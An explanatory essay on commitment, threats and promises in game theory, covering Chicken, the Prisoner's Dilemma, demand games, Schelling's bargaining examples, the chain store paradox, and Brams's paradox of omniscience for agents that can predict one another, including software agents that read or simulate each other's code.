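# Commitment and Precommitment Between Agents That Can Predict One Another

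## Games, predictions and what counts as a commitment

In game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best action depends on what others do, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future choices. It makes a stated action certain, or at least more likely, even when another action would then give the agent a better outcome. The usual example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Bertrand Russell's *Common sense and nuclear warfare* compared it to the brinkmanship of governments in the nuclear stalemate. Suppose one driver rips off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other. She wins by limiting her own options, because she can no longer swerve and the other driver must do so to avoid a crash.

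That would make no sense if she were alone on the road. An extra option never hurts a person whose choice involves nobody else, because she can always ignore it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out, an extra option can hurt her once other people adjust their behaviour to what they see she can do. The economist Thomas Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The missing wheel works only if the second driver predicts what will happen if he holds his course, so much depends on how well each side can predict the other.

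### Three games

The payoffs for Chicken below come from *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017). They are ranks from 4 (a player's best outcome) to 1 (the worst), with the row player's number first.

| Chicken | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **She swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **She goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If he goes straight, her best response is to swerve, which gives her 2 rather than 1. If he swerves, her best response is to go straight, which gives her 4 rather than 3. So what each player should do depends on what they expect the other to do.

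Not every game has this feature. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two robbers and invite each to confess. One who confesses alone goes free while the partner serves ten years. If both confess they serve five years each, and if neither does, two years each. Staying silent is cooperation with the partner and confessing is defection. With the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use, the table looks like this:

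| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Some versions have 2 in the last cell, which doesn't change the order of the outcomes.) A player who defects gets 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. A *dominant strategy* is an action that gives a player a better outcome than any alternative, whatever the other player does. Defecting is dominant for each robber, so both defect and get 1, although they could have had 3 by keeping silent. Agreeing beforehand to keep silent does not help, because each still does better by breaking the agreement.

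The third game is about dividing money. Two players each name a share of $10. If the two demands total $10 or less, each player gets the share named; otherwise both get nothing. Players may name any amount, but three possible demands are enough to show the structure:

| Demand game | He demands $3 | He demands $5 | He demands $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She demands $3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **She demands $5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
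| **She demands $7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Her best response is always to ask for exactly what his demand leaves over. If she expects him to ask for $7, she does best to ask for $3.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own. The economist Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) describes it as a complete prediction. The description fits because, if everyone expected an equilibrium, nobody would have a reason to deviate from it. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual defection. Chicken has two in which one driver swerves and the other does not, plus a third in which both choose at random. If the ranks are treated as amounts, each driver in the third equilibrium tosses a fair coin, they crash a quarter of the time, and each averages 2.5. In the demand game,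 every pair of demands that adds up to exactly $10 is an equilibrium, including $9 and $1 as well as $5 and $5. The pair in which both demand the full $10 is also an equilibrium, since neither can get anything by asking for less.

When a game has several equilibria, the payoffs alone do not settle which one the players will reach, but a commitment can. *Backward induction* shows how. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define it as working from the end of a game, by finding the best last move in each case, taking those moves as given, then finding the best move before them, and so on back to the start. Suppose that in a game of Chicken she moves first and he sees her move. If she swerves, he goes straight and she gets 2, but if she goes straight, he swerves and she gets 4, so she goes straight. Moving first and visibly has the same effect as throwing the wheel away. In the demand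 game, a player who can fix a demand of $9 where the other can see it leaves him a choice between $1 and nothing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, moving first gives no advantage. If one robber chooses first and the second sees his choice, the second does better by defecting either way. The first robber anticipates this and defects too. Moving first can help only when the other player's best response depends on the first player's move.

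Moving "first" here depends mainly on whether the other player learns of the move, rather than on when it is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two firms, one of which settles its marketing campaign months before its rival does. If the rival never learns of the decision, the firms effectively move simultaneously. Similarly, a driver who secretly removes her steering wheel the night before has bound herself but gains nothing, because the other driver doesn't know she has done it.

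### What binds, and what only looks as if it does

Intentions, plans and commitments have quite different effects on an opponent, though people often speak of them as if they were much the same. A useful way to tell them apart in the game of Chicken is to ask what a driver can do if the other driver throws his steering wheel out of the window first. A driver who only intends or plans to go straight can still swerve, but one who is committed to going straight cannot.

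Suppose she only intends to go straight. She can drop that intention, and when she sees his wheel land on the road she will swerve, because she prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1. He can predict this. Announcing her intention adds little, because a driver who meant to swerve at the last moment would announce the same thing (game theorists call such statements cheap talk). He has reason to yield only to the extent that he thinks she is stubborn or too slow to change course.

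A plan covers more cases. For example, she might resolve to hold her course until he is fifty metres away, then swerve if he has not swerved by then. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing an agent might observe; game theorists more often call it a strategy. An agent that adopts a policy may still be able to depart from it. An opponent who reasons by backward induction checks each instruction in her plan and disregards any that she would have reason to disobey when she reached it. He will therefore disregard an instruction to crash into anyone who fails to yield, because she would have reason to swerve instead.

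If a driver in a game of Chicken says, perhaps sincerely, that she knows herself and never swerves, she is forecasting her behavior, not committing to it. Her forecast may be useful evidence, since she has watched herself drive for longer than the other driver has. But she can still either swerve or go straight, and she may have good reason to revise the forecast if she sees that he has thrown his steering wheel onto the road.

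A fixed disposition is the hardest case. Suppose a driver goes straight every time by temperament. If the other driver knows this, he should treat her exactly as he would a driver with no steering wheel. The two cases differ in whether he could have influenced her earlier. A driver who throws away her wheel chooses to do so because she expects him to yield, and he may be able to talk or frighten her out of it, for instance by getting rid of his own wheel first. Nothing he does beforehand will change a temperament that a driver already has. The driver with the fixed temperament is an unresponsive agent, one who acts the same whatever others do, while the driver who decides to commit is responsive until she binds herself.

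The line is not perfectly sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stingy man who tips generously for his reputation until generosity becomes a habit. At that point, an economist has no evidence left for calling him stingy. If he had cultivated the habit deliberately, to become someone others could rely on, it would seem fair to call that a slow kind of commitment.

Dispositions can also shape outcomes among agents that don't reason. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who studied a version of the demand game in which each individual is born with a demand and those who get more leave more offspring. Suppose half the population always asks for two thirds of the resource and half for one third. The greedy type gets two thirds when it meets a modest partner and nothing when it meets another greedy one, so it averages one third, the same as the modest type.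 A newcomer who always asks for half averages only a quarter and dies out. A fixed large demand does well here only while enough others ask for little.

Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* gives two conditions that distinguish a commitment, such as a driver throwing away her steering wheel in a game of chicken, from a mere intention. The other player must be able to observe the commitment, or anyone could claim to have made one. It must also be irreversible, since otherwise the game carries on as if nobody had made it. In practice irreversibility comes in degrees. A driver who has jammed her steering, so that swerving takes great effort, is more likely to go straight but not certain to. Collins keeps the word "commitment" for unconditional moves like throwing away the wheel and calls conditional ones threats and promises. But an agent can also bind itself to a conditional rule ("if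 you do not pay, I will sue"), and this restricts its later choice just as much. A threat that nothing backs is only a statement of intent, and it is credible only if the other side has reason to believe it. A commitment is a precommitment when the agent makes it before the situation arises, early enough for others to take it into account.

### How one agent can predict another

A predictor here is an agent that forms a better-than-chance belief about another agent's choice before choosing its own action. Brams and Kilgour assume only that the predictor is right with some probability above one half and that the other player knows this probability. Philosophers have long discussed Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty, depending on what it expects a person to choose. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) stresses that Robert Nozick, who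 introduced the problem to philosophy, required only that the predictions be highly accurate, which also excluded time travel from the problem.

Brams and Kilgour leave open where the accuracy of a prediction comes from. The most familiar source is knowledge of the other side's incentives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers went through each possible American move, the likely Soviet reaction and their own reaction to that. One weakness of this method is that people get the incentives wrong. Analysts have often modelled the crisis as Chicken, which implies that Kennedy most wanted to bomb the missile sites while the Soviets backed down. Brams and Kilgour dispute this, citing his written offer to lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion if the missiles were removed. Scholars who have read the letters still disagree about how Kennedy ranked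 the outcomes, so his opponents in 1962 are unlikely to have been sure.

The other weakness is that correct incentives may not single out an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while his pursuer waits at one of them. If he finds a reason to choose a particular bridge, she can find it too, which gives him a reason to choose another. The best either can do is randomise, and then neither can foresee the other's actual choice.

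Statistics on past behaviour avoid some of this difficulty. A driver who has held her course in forty races will probably do so in the next, whatever her payoffs are. People constantly rely on such records, which they call reputation, and software can keep far longer ones. Statistics can't help when a situation has no precedent, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example.

People also seem to be worse at reading minds than they think. The encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki that quickly inferring others' hidden beliefs and wishes takes more computation than people can manage, unless they know each other very well or meet under tight rules, as in a team sport. If he is right, much of what looks like prediction between humans is fast negotiation, as when two strangers on a crowded pavement avoid a collision by exchanging small signals until they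 have settled who goes where.

The remaining methods work only for software. One is to run a copy of the other agent to see what it does, which is impossible with a human opponent. Two agents that learned in the same way from similar data may already be close to copies of each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the method with the trust game, where one player may send $10 to another, the money triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. By backward induction, a selfish receiver returns nothing, so the sender sends nothing. But if the sender can first run the receiver's program to see what it does with $30, a receiver that finds itself with $30 can't be sure whether it is in the test or the real game, so it has some reason to return a good part of the money. The method fails if each program begins by running the other, because then neither ever finishes.

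The other method is to prove what the opponent will do. An agent that can read its opponent's code may be able to do this without running the code, and theorists have described programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate. Humans can't do anything comparable, but software can in principle, at least when the opponent's code is simple enough to reason about.

These methods differ in the commitments they can detect. Someone who knows only a driver's incentives has to see the driver throw the steering wheel out of the window to know that the driver can't swerve. Someone who can read the program that steers the car can know it will go straight if the program contains no instruction to swerve and nobody can alter it before the cars meet. An agent run by such a program could therefore commit itself through an internal resolve alone, which could be as binding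 and as visible to the reader as removing the wheel.

Whether being predicted constrains an agent depends on the game. In Chicken, it appears to help the agent. If a driver knows that her opponent foresees her choice perfectly, she goes straight and he swerves. The better forecaster comes off worse, a result that Brams and Kilgour call the paradox of omniscience. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a predictor who cares only about his own payoff defects whatever he foresees, so his foresight makes no difference. In the trust game, being predicted does constrain the receiver.

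An agent can escape pressure by not responding to it if its opponent knows in time that it won't respond. In the game of Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing away his steering wheel if the other driver will go straight regardless. A sensible driver who knows this about his opponent will keep his wheel, but if he finds out too late, the two will crash.

When both sides commit, both can end up worse off than if only one had. If one driver removes her steering wheel, she gets 4 and the other driver gets 2, but if both do, each gets 1. Similarly, two people who each commit to demanding $7 get nothing. Each would like to have committed first, but when agents can work through one another's reasoning before either has moved, it is not obvious what being first would mean.

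## How threats and promises become credible

A driver who throws away her steering wheel removes her own option to turn. Most people who bargain can't remove their options this way, so they have to change which option they would want to take. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) shows how this can work in the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, as the seller knows, and the seller would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Both prefer any price in between to no deal. This makes the bargain hard to settle, because whatever price one side insists on, the other knows that the first would back down if it had to.

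The buyer can declare that he will never pay more than $16,000. But he would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000, so the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose he first makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $18,000 would then leave him $3,000 worse off than walking away. If the seller sees the contract, she can take $16,000 or keep the house.

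The penalty has to be large enough to stop the buyer from backing down. If it were only $3,000, the buyer would still gain from any price below $17,000, and a seller who worked this out would hold out for nearly that much. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) treats commitment in general as a penalty that an agent attaches to all of its actions except one. The commitment is firm if the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain by backing down.

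So fewer options can mean more bargaining power, and some ordinary strengths become handicaps. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks until the officials would lose their positions if they settled for less than $2, and government negotiators bound by a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to change. A man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. In each case one side can no longer give way, so the other has the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage, a term Schelling borrows from accident law. After the bet, the seller of the house has that chance, and she sells for $16,000 unless she has already bound herself to $19,000 in the same way.

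### Threats, warnings, promises and offers

The buyer's bet fixes what he will do whatever the seller does, whereas a threat, in Schelling's usage, fixes a response to a particular act. The threatener would rather not carry out that response if the act happened. A landowner who tells a trespasser that she will shoot him is making a threat. If she says she will call the police, which she would be glad to do, Schelling calls it a warning. To warn the trespasser, she only has to inform him of her incentives, but to threaten him she has to change them. She hopes never to carry out the threat, and a firmer commitment makes it less likely that she will have to. As Schelling wrote in the earlier essay, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

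A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling and Slantchev (2014, *National Security Strategy*) both argue that the target only has to believe the threat and prefer complying. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history on the Bhats and Charans, revered bards of western India, who carried bullion through country where a strong armed escort would not have protected it. If robbers approached, a bard announced that he would gash his own limbs and finally kill himself, and the robbers generally left him alone because they feared having his blood on their heads.

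Relative harm does matter once mistakes are possible. Suppose a threatener gains $100 if the target heeds the threat, and carrying it out costs the threatener $5,000. The threat is worth making if the target will ignore it 1 percent of the time (expected gain $99, expected cost $50), but not if the target will ignore it 3 percent of the time (expected gain $97, expected cost $150).

A promise is a commitment that the other party wants and can hold the promiser to. People need promises whenever one side acts later and could gain by cheating. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This right is valuable because lenders would avoid a company that nobody could sue. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to let his captive go but fears being identified. The captive would gladly swear never to identify him, but the oath alone would not be binding.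 To make it binding, the captive might have to confess to something shameful, or commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

Most threats also need a promise, because a target who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. *The Strategy of Conflict* gives the example of a man with a gun and six bullets who holds up twenty others. The twenty can capture him without losing anyone if they can commit both to rushing him unless he surrenders and to sparing his life if he does. If he doesn't believe they will spare him, the threat gives him no reason to surrender.

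Threats and offers have the same form. "If you do this, I will do that, and otherwise not" describes a robbery as well as a sale. Robert Nozick tried to separate them in his essay *Coercion* (1969). On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets it out, one person coerces another if she aims to stop him from doing something, she credibly tells him that she will attach a consequence that makes it less attractive, and he refrains partly to avoid that consequence. Withdrawing a good offer can also make an act less attractive, so Nozick adds a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat, unlike an offer, would leave the person who refuses it worse off than this baseline. A robber's victim who keeps her wallet gets hurt, which is worse than the ordinary evening she would otherwise have had, while a customer who turns down a package holiday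 is no worse off than if it had never been offered.

But "expected" can mean what someone predicts or what he has a right to. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day, and who proposes one morning to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat one another. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts a case in which the recipient prefers the predicted baseline. A dealer who normally sells an addict his dose for $20 refuses one day to sell unless the addict also does him an unpleasant favor. This too is a threat, because the addict prefers the usual arrangement, even if it is morally bad.

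Other philosophers have proposed different baselines. Michael Gorr would let the recipient's preferences decide every case. An employer who says that shirkers will lose their jobs would then be coercing workers, since they would prefer to get their wages for nothing. Alan Wertheimer asks whether refusing would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be. According to the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before but threatens nobody. Frankfurt would instead ask what would have happened without the proposer. David Zimmerman adds that the proposer may be the reason the alternative is so bad, as when an employer offers starvation wages on an island after preventing anyone from building a boat.

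In the demand game, this choice can determine whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. Suppose again that she has fixed her demand at $9, which leaves him $1 or nothing. The philosopher Hillel Steiner compared *a*, the value to the recipient of complying; *b*, the value of not complying; and *n*, what he would have had if nobody had made the proposal. A proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*, and a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*. (*Coercive Offers* objects that *a* need not exceed *b* in an offer, since the recipient may do better by declining a poor one, but that doesn't affect this case.) Here *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. If he would otherwise have had nobody to split the money with, *n* is 0 and she is offering him a dollar. But she is threatening him if they would otherwise have split it evenly, because *n* is then 5. The payoffs of the game don't include *n*, so an agent that means to resist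 threats and accept offers has to get it from somewhere else.

### Why a costly threat fails against someone who reasons backward

Nash equilibrium does not rule out empty threats. Suppose a shop owner says she will start a ruinous price war against any rival who opens nearby, and all potential rivals stay away. This is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The rivals would lose money by entering, and the threat costs the owner nothing because she never has to carry it out. According to Econlib's biography of the German economist Reinhard Selten, he introduced *subgame perfection* in 1965 to discard equilibria that make no economic sense. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward, when the players know everything that has happened so far. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the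 players never expect to reach. The shop owner's threat fails this test because, in the subgame that begins after a rival has opened, a price war would only cost her money.

Selten then found a case in which he didn't trust his own concept. A chain store has branches in twenty towns and faces one potential rival in each. The rivals decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each sees what happened in earlier towns.

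| What happens in a town | Chain gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Rival enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

If the chain and its rivals reason backward from the last town, all twenty rivals enter and the chain earns 40. In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters. Nothing the chain does in the nineteenth town can change that, so it shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. The chain would earn more if fighting the first three entrants deterred the rest. It would then earn nothing in three towns and 5 in each of the other seventeen, for a total of 85.

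Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement" between the theory and how people would plausibly play. He thought explaining human behavior would require a theory of limited rationality. The economist Robert Rosenthal replied that players should assign a probability to every later choice and reason backward from those probabilities instead of assuming perfect play. With Selten's payoffs, a price war in the first town costs the chain 2, and it gains 3 for each later rival the war deters. If fighting lowers each of the nineteen remaining rivals' chance of entering by even 4 percentage points, the chain gains more than it loses on average. In the nineteenth town, with one rival left, fighting would have to lower the chance of entry by about 67 percentage points to be worthwhile.

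David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) showed where such doubts could come from when everyone is fully rational. If rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early entrants, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary. Rivals understand that the chain may be only pretending to enjoy price wars, but they would lose just as much in a price war with a pretender. With Selten's payoffs, a rival stays out if he thinks a price war is more likely than not. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a rival with *n* towns left to play, including his own, stays out if he thinks the probability that the chain enjoys price wars is greater than (1/2)^*n*. A probability of 1 percent is enough to keep rivals out of the first fourteen towns, but not the last six, where the chain has too little left to protect.

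Backward reasoning defeats a costly threat completely only if everyone is certain about everyone else's incentives and expects everyone else to be certain too. A tiny doubt restores most of the threat's force in a long series of encounters, though it does little in a single one. The doubt must also give rivals a reason to stay away, which a suspicion that the chain is unusually timid would not do.

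### Committing to a coin toss

So far the agents have committed to particular actions, but they can sometimes do better by committing to a probability of taking each action. In this game she chooses the row and he chooses the column.

| | He plays L | He plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **She plays D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U gives her 1 more than D whatever he does, so without commitment she plays U. He answers with L, and she gets 1. She would much prefer him to play R, but he plays it only if he expects D. If she visibly commits to D, he plays R and she gets 2, even though D is worse for her than U in both columns.

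Now suppose she commits to playing U with probability *p* and D otherwise. His average payoff is *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so he is willing to play R as long as *p* is no more than one half. When he plays R, she gets 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, on average, so she wants the highest *p* at which he still plays R. If he breaks ties in her favor, she can set *p* to one half and get 2.5. If she doesn't want to rely on that, she can set *p* to 0.49, which makes R strictly better for him and gives her 2.49.

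Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2006) showed that a computer can quickly find the best such commitment in any two-player game of this kind. For each of his possible replies, the computer finds the best mix for her among those that make that reply best for him. It then chooses the mix that gives her the most. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends this work to a leader who can also commit to payments that depend on the outcome. Payments do not help her in this game. If she commits to U and pays him 1 for playing R, she keeps only 2.

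Committing to a single action can backfire, as it would for a fugitive who announced which bridge he was going to cross. But Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir (2010) proved that in two-player games, a leader who can commit to any probabilistic mix of actions does at least as well as she would if both players moved simultaneously. She can always commit to the mix she would have used in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the other player's equilibrium reply is still a best reply to it.

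The other player must know the odds but not the result. If he could see the coin land, he would play L after U and R after D, and she would average 1.5, which is less than she gets by committing to D. He must also believe that she tosses the coin, even though she would rather play U every time once he has chosen R. A single play of U doesn't show whether she tossed it. If he can watch her play many times, he can estimate her odds, just as a burglar who watches a guard's rounds for a month can estimate how often the guard checks each door. If he meets her only once, he has to inspect the coin.

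### What people use to bind themselves

Slantchev lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's later payoffs, and manipulating risk. The first two have many versions, each of which can fail.

The simplest way to make a threat or promise credible is to destroy one's other options. A small force that cannot retreat makes a promise to defend a place more believable than a larger force with ships waiting to evacuate it. But an agent that has destroyed its other options cannot correct a mistake. If union officials have made it impossible for themselves to accept less than $2, and the firm cannot pay more than $1.60, the strike goes ahead though neither side wants it. Schelling lists this among the general risks of commitment, since an agent may commit to a position the other side is unable to concede.

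A contract leaves the option open but attaches a penalty to it, and the person who would collect the penalty may be willing to renegotiate. In the case of the house, the seller can offer the third party who holds the $5,000 bet a modest sum to cancel it, adding that otherwise she will sell for $16,000. The third party should accept, because he collects nothing from the bet if the house sells at that price. The buyer could make the bet harder to cancel by placing it with many people, since the seller would then have to find and pay all of them. He could also deal with a firm whose business depends on never releasing anyone, but his commitment would then depend on the firm's reputation for enforcing its contracts.

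Delegation comes in two forms. One is to send an agent with instructions that nobody can change in time, such as a buyer whose board has authorized $16,000 and will not meet again for months. This fails if the other side finds a way to reach the board. The other form is to give the decision to somebody with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a minor collision more convincingly than a driver can, because it will face thousands of other claimants who are watching what it does. But an agent's incentives may also work against the employer. A negotiator whose bonus depends on reaching a deal, rather than on its terms, will make concessions that the employer would have refused.

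The insurance company relies on its reputation, which Schelling thought was sometimes the only means available. Reputation requires an audience that can see both the original commitment and what happened afterward, so a party with no public to answer to may insist on secret talks. It also requires clear terms. If a government says it will punish "serious" violations, both sides would like to agree after a violation that it was not serious, and the potential violator can foresee this. One remedy is to divide a large threat into small ones. A donor is unlikely to end all aid to a country over misused funds, since that would hurt both governments, but it can cut the aid slightly each time funds are misused to build a record. Parties can divide promises in the same way. Two people who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does can alternate small payments, so that neither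 has more than one installment at risk.

None of this helps someone who deals with a stranger once and in private. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can make some threats and promises credible in such cases. In one example, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase from a man who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. A calculating victim would let the matter go, and a thief who knew this would take the briefcase. A victim known to fly into a rage would probably keep his briefcase and so avoid going to court. Guilt can support promises in the same way, by making it painful to cheat even when nobody would find out.

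Frank's argument requires the emotion to be visible to other people and hard to fake. Blushing and some facial expressions fit this fairly well, since few people can produce them at will. But the more people trust such signs, the more a good actor can gain by imitating them, and checking whether someone is sincere takes time and effort. Frank concluded that honest people and cheats would coexist, with the honest ones watchful enough to keep cheats from taking over. Emotion can also prompt the wrong response, as when a man who cannot control his anger goes to court over a briefcase that someone took by accident.

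### Why power makes promises harder

A strong agent can often make credible threats easily. If it would lose almost nothing by punishing someone, its threat is close to a warning. Making its promises credible can be harder. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that whoever performs first under an agreement has no assurance that the other party will perform afterward, unless a power over both can compel it. A state provides this assurance to its subjects by punishing those who break their contracts, but no higher power can compel the state to keep its own promises.

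Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989) studied this problem in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings had difficulty borrowing and got poor terms, partly because no one could force a king to repay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained control over taxation and spending, and many of its members came from the classes that lent the money. This loss of power gave the Crown something like what Schelling called the right to be sued, and it could borrow far more. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. England was at war with France for most of that period, which explains why the government wanted the money but not why people were willing to lend it.

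No higher authority can enforce agreements between states. James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided instead. One of his answers was that they may be unable to commit to a division that both would prefer to war. Robert Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause many of these failures.

Suppose two countries divide $10 in each of two periods. In each period, the rising country proposes a division, and the declining country accepts it or goes to war. War costs each side $2, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining country would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second.

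If the declining country fights now, it expects 0.7 × 20 − 2 = $12. If it waits, a war in the second period would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −$1 to it. It would rather get nothing than fight then, so the rising country will offer it nothing. The most it can get by keeping the peace is therefore the whole $10 of the first period, which is less than $12, so it fights now.

The rising country expects only 0.3 × 20 − 2 = $4 from the war. If the declining country took all $10 now and $4 later, it would have $14 and the rising country $6, and both would be better off than if they fought. The rising country could sincerely offer this split, but both sides already know that in the second period it would be strong enough to keep the $4.

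The change in strength causes the war, since the declining country's initial advantage would not produce it alone. If that country's chance of winning stayed at 0.7, a war in the second period would be worth $5 to it, so it could count on getting that much later. The rising country could then keep the peace by offering $7 now and $5 later. The result also depends on who makes the last proposal. If the declining country could propose the division in the second period, it could get $3, because the rising country would expect only $7 from fighting. The declining country could then get up to $13 from peace and would have no reason to attack.

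The rising country could also prevent the war by binding itself to pay a little over $2 in the second period, if it had a way to do so. Schelling had noticed a similar problem in the nuclear arms race. A nation about to acquire an unbeatable surprise weapon might want to renounce it so that its enemy would not strike first in desperation, but it would have to make the renunciation binding. He suggested that hostages might work, and imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia. Hostages work only if the other side knows how much they matter, and a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he is fond of her.

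## What changes when one agent can foresee the other's choice

In the game of Chicken, a driver whose opponent can foresee her choice doesn't need to throw away her steering wheel, because he will swerve once he knows that she is going straight. The political scientist Steven Brams named this the paradox of omniscience. In *Superior Beings*, first published in 1983, Brams (2007) uses game theory to examine how an all-knowing or all-powerful being would act in a contest with an ordinary person. The argument applies to any predictor who is accurate enough, divine or not.

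### Why the all-knowing driver loses

The argument has three premises:

1. He predicts her choice correctly.
2. She knows that he does.
3. He takes whichever action is best for him, given his prediction.

The first and third premises leave only two of the four outcomes of Chicken. Either she goes straight and he swerves, which gives her 4 and him 2, or she swerves and he goes straight, which gives her 2 and him 4. She knows by the second premise that these are the only possible outcomes, so she goes straight.

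The argument requires that he can foresee her choice, that she knows he can, and that he will act on what he foresees. If she doesn't know about his foresight, she may well swerve out of caution, and he can take advantage of that by going straight. If he is too stubborn to act on what he foresees, she can't count on him to swerve.

The paradox also depends on an unstated assumption that she chooses without seeing what he has done. If he expects her to swerve and throws his steering wheel out of the window where she can see it, she will swerve and make his prediction true. Either prediction can fulfil itself in Chicken, so the paradox requires his prediction to depend on her choice, rather than her choice on his prediction.

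*The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams's chapter in the same book, looks for the paradox in all 78 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. It arises in six games, where neither player has a dominant strategy and the player whose choice is foreseen gets her best outcome while the predictor gets something worse. Brams and Kilgour add that all six have two equilibria in which neither player randomises. The predictor's foresight in effect lets the other player choose between them.

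In two more games, she gets her second-best outcome and he gets his second-worst, although another outcome would be better for both. They can't reach it because if she made the choice it requires, he would do even better with a different reply, and she knows he would choose that reply. He would therefore gain from being able to promise not to use what he foresees.

### How accurate the prediction has to be

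Brams and Kilgour worked out what happens when the predictor is only usually right. Call her two actions *s*₁ and *s*₂, and his best replies to them *t*₁ and *t*₂. Her payoffs are:

| | He plays *t*₁ | He plays *t*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays *s*₁** | *a*₁₁ | *a*₁₂ |
| **She plays *s*₂** | *a*₂₁ | *a*₂₂ |

He predicts correctly with probability *p*, whichever action she takes. If she plays *s*₁, he foresees it with probability *p* and replies with *t*₁, so she expects *p a*₁₁ + (1 − *p*) *a*₁₂. If she plays *s*₂, she expects *p a*₂₂ + (1 − *p*) *a*₂₁. Write Δ₁ for *a*₂₁ − *a*₁₂, which is how much better *s*₂ is for her when he predicts wrongly, and Δ₂ for *a*₁₁ − *a*₂₂, which is how much better *s*₁ is when he predicts correctly. If both are positive, she does better with *s*₁ once *p* is above

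*p* = Δ₁ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂).

If one is positive and the other negative, the same action is better for her at every level of accuracy.

The formula also applies to Chicken, though Brams and Kilgour don't work out that case. Let *s*₁ be going straight. If he predicts wrongly, swerving gives her 3 and going straight gives her 1, so Δ₁ is 2. If he predicts correctly, going straight gives her 4 and swerving gives her 2, so Δ₂ is also 2. The threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so she should go straight against any predictor who does better than chance.

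That result comes from treating ranks as amounts, which makes a crash only slightly worse than swerving alone. If a crash gives each driver −20 instead of 1, Δ₁ rises to 23 and the threshold becomes 23/25, or 0.92. She then needs to believe he is a very good predictor before she goes straight.

With these payoffs, a predictor can do worse by becoming more accurate. If he is right 90 percent of the time, she swerves, so he goes straight nine times out of ten and averages 3.9. If he is right 95 percent of the time, she goes straight, so he swerves in most races, crashes in one out of twenty, and averages 0.9. Perfect foresight would raise his average only to 2.

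The calculation treats her choice as evidence about what he has already predicted. Decision theorists disagree about whether it should, for the same reasons they disagree about Newcomb's problem.

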